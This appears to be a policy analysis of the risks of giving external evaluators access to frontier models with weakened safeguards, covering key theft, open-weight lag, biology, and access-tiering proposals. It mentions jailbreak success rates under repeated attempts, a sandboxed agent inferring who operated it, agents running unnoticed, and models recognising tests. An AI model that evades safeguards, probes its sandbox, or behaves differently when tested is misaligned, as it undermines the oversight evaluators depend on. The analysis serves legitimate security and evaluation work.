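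Testers can use the same models to protect themselves. UK AISI spent two weeks having frontier models search a copy of its research platform for faults, and they found one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. So *P* does not have to rise with capability, but it probably will for a tester that does not improve its security. Capable agents can also reveal more to a thief who takes control of them. In another exercise, UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, and the agent worked out which organisation was running it, who one of the operators was and what some of the recent research had been.

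The Zero Energy times show how *m* changes. The table gives the number of median-length attacks a thief could finish one after another before losing access.

| Time before the developer cuts off access | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0 | 1 |
| 3 days, about as long as UK AISI's agents ran unnoticed in July | 1 | 4 |
| 3 weeks, as in the METR theft | 11 | 32 |

A thief could also run many attacks at once, up to the account's limit. A developer that responded within a day would usually have stopped even the first attack with GPT-6 Astra, but would usually have been too late with GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run would have finished before a developer that took six hours to respond could stop it. Detecting a theft and then cancelling the key is therefore becoming a weaker defence against hacking, and measures that don't depend on detection, such as usage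 caps and keys that work only from the tester's network, matter more.

### How long a stolen variant stays valuable

A stolen hacking model gives a thief an advantage only until an open-weight model can do the same things. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

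If that gap holds, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November 2026, some time between March and June 2027. UK AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the larger jumps that closed models have made since April. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, still trailed the leading American models.

A gap that shrinks in months can still grow in ability. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months, and open models are *L* months behind, a closed model can handle tasks longer by a factor of

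2^(*L*/*d*)

If the lag and the doubling time are both eight months, the factor is 2. If the lag falls to five and a half months and the doubling time to four, the factor rises to about 2.6. These doubling times are invented, but UK AISI has found that the real doubling time for hacking tasks is a few months and has been getting shorter. A thief may therefore have a larger advantage than before, but for less time. This favours criminals who are ready to attack at once over anyone who steals a model to use later.

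The closest alternative to a stolen variant is the public version of the same model, and its safeguards have improved. On OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying, and 20 independent attempts with an 8.5% chance each would have an 83% chance of at least one success. The true figure would be lower because real attempts resemble one another. OpenAI also watches accounts it considers high-risk more closely.

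Other evidence suggests that safeguards on public models remain unreliable. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, got detailed plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026). Someone who wants such plans gains little from stealing a tester's key. A stolen key would probably help much more with advanced hacking, where OpenAI has concentrated its newest safeguards.

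### When the objection grows stronger

In the previous section's invented figures, the yearly risk of a disaster from stolen keys is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that testers prevent one is 1 in 8,000. If one disaster counts as 100,000 units of harm, the expected loss is 10 units and the expected benefit of testing is 12.5. The table shows what happens when a new model is three times as dangerous.

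| What changes | *P* | *m* | *H* | Expected loss | Value of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 0.2% | 1 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Harm triples | 5% | 0.2% | 3 | 30 | 37.5 |
| Harm triples, and thieves are twice as likely to get in and to do damage in time | 10% | 0.4% | 3 | 120 | 37.5 |
| Harm triples, security keeps pace, and the developer's own tests miss twice as many dangers | 5% | 0.2% | 3 | 30 | 75 |

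If models become more dangerous and nothing else changes, the objection becomes neither stronger nor weaker, because the harm from a theft and the harm from an overlooked ability grow in the same proportion. The objection becomes stronger if thieves improve faster than security, and weaker if developers become more likely to overlook a dangerous ability. A developer who argues that a model is now too dangerous to share with testers leaves out that the same danger makes proper testing more important.

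Developers' tests appear to be getting less reliable. Axios reports that many frontier models score so highly on routine hacking tests that the tests no longer distinguish between them, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. However, OpenAI had already said that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for Astra, so Zero Energy is not an example of outsiders catching something a developer had missed. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. UK AISI's result made OpenAI's rating more credible but did not change it.

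Better safeguards strengthen the objection in two ways. They make a stolen variant without safeguards more valuable compared with the public model, and they reduce the harm that an undiscovered ability would do in the public model, so finding it matters less. Somebody still has to confirm that the safeguards work, but a tester can do that through the normal interface with every filter on.

### Biology

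A model can carry out a hacking attack itself, but a biological attack still requires somebody to obtain materials, grow a pathogen and keep it alive, and much of the skill this takes comes from practice. Better advice doesn't remove this work, so for a thief with no laboratory or training, *m* may hardly rise as models improve. A trained biologist or a state programme could use the same advice much more effectively.

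A stolen key is also less useful if it stops working before a project is finished. A thief can collect the answers to a biology question in minutes, but laboratory work goes wrong, and people need help with it as they go. If a project takes six months and the key works for three weeks, the thief has the model's help for only about an eighth of that time. More capable models could weaken this protection by covering more of the likely problems in their first answers, and it would weaken further if robotic laboratories began carrying out a model's instructions.

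*H* is harder to limit in biology. A company can patch a software flaw within days of learning about it, but developing a vaccine takes months at best, and an outbreak can spread far beyond its first victims. A stolen biology model may also stay valuable for longer, because a correct recipe stays dangerous. The gap of 4 to 7 months applies only to hacking, and UK AISI says not to draw conclusions from it about other abilities.

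Some dangerous biology software may be hard to restrict. In October, UK AISI tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information, to find out whether restricting such tools to approved users still works. If a capable agent can rebuild a tool from the paper that describes it, withholding the tool from testers achieves little.

These differences are a reason to decide separately for each field. A biology test made up of written questions gives a thief less to exploit quickly, but the worst case is far worse, and few people outside the developer have any reason besides testing to hold the model. For biology, strict control over transcripts is probably more useful than a fast response to stolen keys.

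### Fewer testers with deeper access

One response to a more dangerous model is to give deeper access to fewer people. OpenAI already does something like this with its Daybreak customers. Suppose a tester with ordinary access has a 30% chance of finding a hidden danger, and deeper access raises this to 50%. Two testers with ordinary access who work independently have a 51% chance between them, so one tester with deep access does almost as well, and there is one fewer tester from whom the model could be stolen.

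However, the arrangement gives up the chance to check one tester's results against another's, and those results can differ. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. UK AISI then found that the same model broke into a hardened network in all 11 completed runs. The results may differ because the targets were different or because UK AISI mistakenly gave the model a head start. If Irregular had been the only tester, nobody outside OpenAI would have known about the conflicting result.

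Kembery and colleagues support giving different groups different levels of access, but warn that too much restriction could concentrate power over advanced AI in a few hands. Too much restriction could also slow safety research while models are still fairly harmless to study, and a university group shut out now will not have learned how to test the models of 2028.

### Access matched to the model's ability

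Charnock and colleagues propose giving testers deeper access as models improve. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk, while grey-box access, which includes fine-tuning, would suit a significant jump in ability. They suggest white-box access when there is a step change in ability, when a release depends on the test results, or when tools that protect both sides' secrets make it feasible.

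Under this plan, testers examine the most dangerous models most thoroughly, which also exposes those models the most. Thieves could still reach helpful-only models, because even the plan's lowest level includes them. The developer must also judge the size of the jump in capability before the tests meant to measure it. Version numbers are a poor guide, since GPT-6.2 Astra sounds like a minor update to GPT-6 Astra but completed Zero Energy in a little over a third of the time.

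A developer could address this by granting access in stages, starting at the lowest level and moving up if the early results exceed a limit agreed in advance. Kembery and colleagues similarly recommend that companies publish the conditions under which they will extend or withdraw each kind of access. Stages take time, however. Charnock and colleagues want testers to have at least 20 working days at every level, and more at the deepest. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, days before its release. Extending access from four days to four weeks would leave a key exposed to theft for seven times as long.

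### Government and classified testing

The US government has been moving towards testing models through its own agencies. In May, NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced agreements with developers that allow tests in classified environments. It said that developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Executive Gov. The National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, has a leading role in a newer voluntary testing programme and wants access to every model, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

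Classified facilities are better protected than a non-profit's rented server, and their staff can use secret knowledge about weapons that a private tester will never see. But limiting access to government does not necessarily mean that fewer people hold the models. A single agency can contain many people, and NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests. Foreign intelligence services also know to target a body that tests every developer's models, and a breach there could expose all of them at once.

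Government testers' access to models also depends on politics. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that the agency lost part of its access to a leading model in June because of an order from its own government. If no private organisation had been testing such models, a dispute like this could have left nobody outside the developer able to examine them.

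Secret testing also does less to build public trust. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the agency's role to a secret regulatory regime. In August, lawmakers criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" while the White House was agreeing secret safety measures with companies, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that the public should not have to accept claims about such systems wholly on faith in institutions. The public has to accept a classified result that way, even when it is correct. UK AISI largely avoided this problem with Zero Energy by publishing its scores and methods.

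### Evaluators inside the company

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues that outside testing should happen during training, because a badly behaved model can do harm inside the company before it is released. This favours embedded evaluators, such as METR's team at Anthropic, who can examine each intermediate version on the premises without taking a copy away. Sending every version to outside organisations would create many new targets for theft.

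As models improve, however, what these evaluators learn about how to build them also becomes more valuable. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who reviews several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The approach is also hard to extend, because a small team cannot cover hacking, biology and deception at every large developer. Embedding suits long investigations of a developer's own systems better than week-long specialised tests.

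### Security that rises with the model

The remaining proposal is to keep a range of testers but require better security from them as models become more dangerous. Anthropic's new conditions for outside hacking tests move toward this, and Charnock and colleagues would restrict the most hazardous test reports to evaluators with strong security. In the example above, this approach keeps *P* and *m* from rising while preserving the value of testing.

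A fixed list of requirements will go out of date, possibly within months. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices and had passed an expert review of its design, but a model still broke into it for $168. A tester's own network may be no better protected. Someone who stole one variant without safeguards could use it to attack the next tester, so one theft would make others more likely.

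Developers could instead have the new model attack a copy of the tester's network before giving the tester access to the model. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total about $2,000, which the developer could cover. Most small organisations would pay much more for a full security audit. The copy would have to be properly isolated, given what happened in the July tests. If any attack succeeded, it would show that the tester was not ready to hold that model. Twelve failures would not prove the network secure, since a thief may have more time, a better model or an accomplice on the staff.
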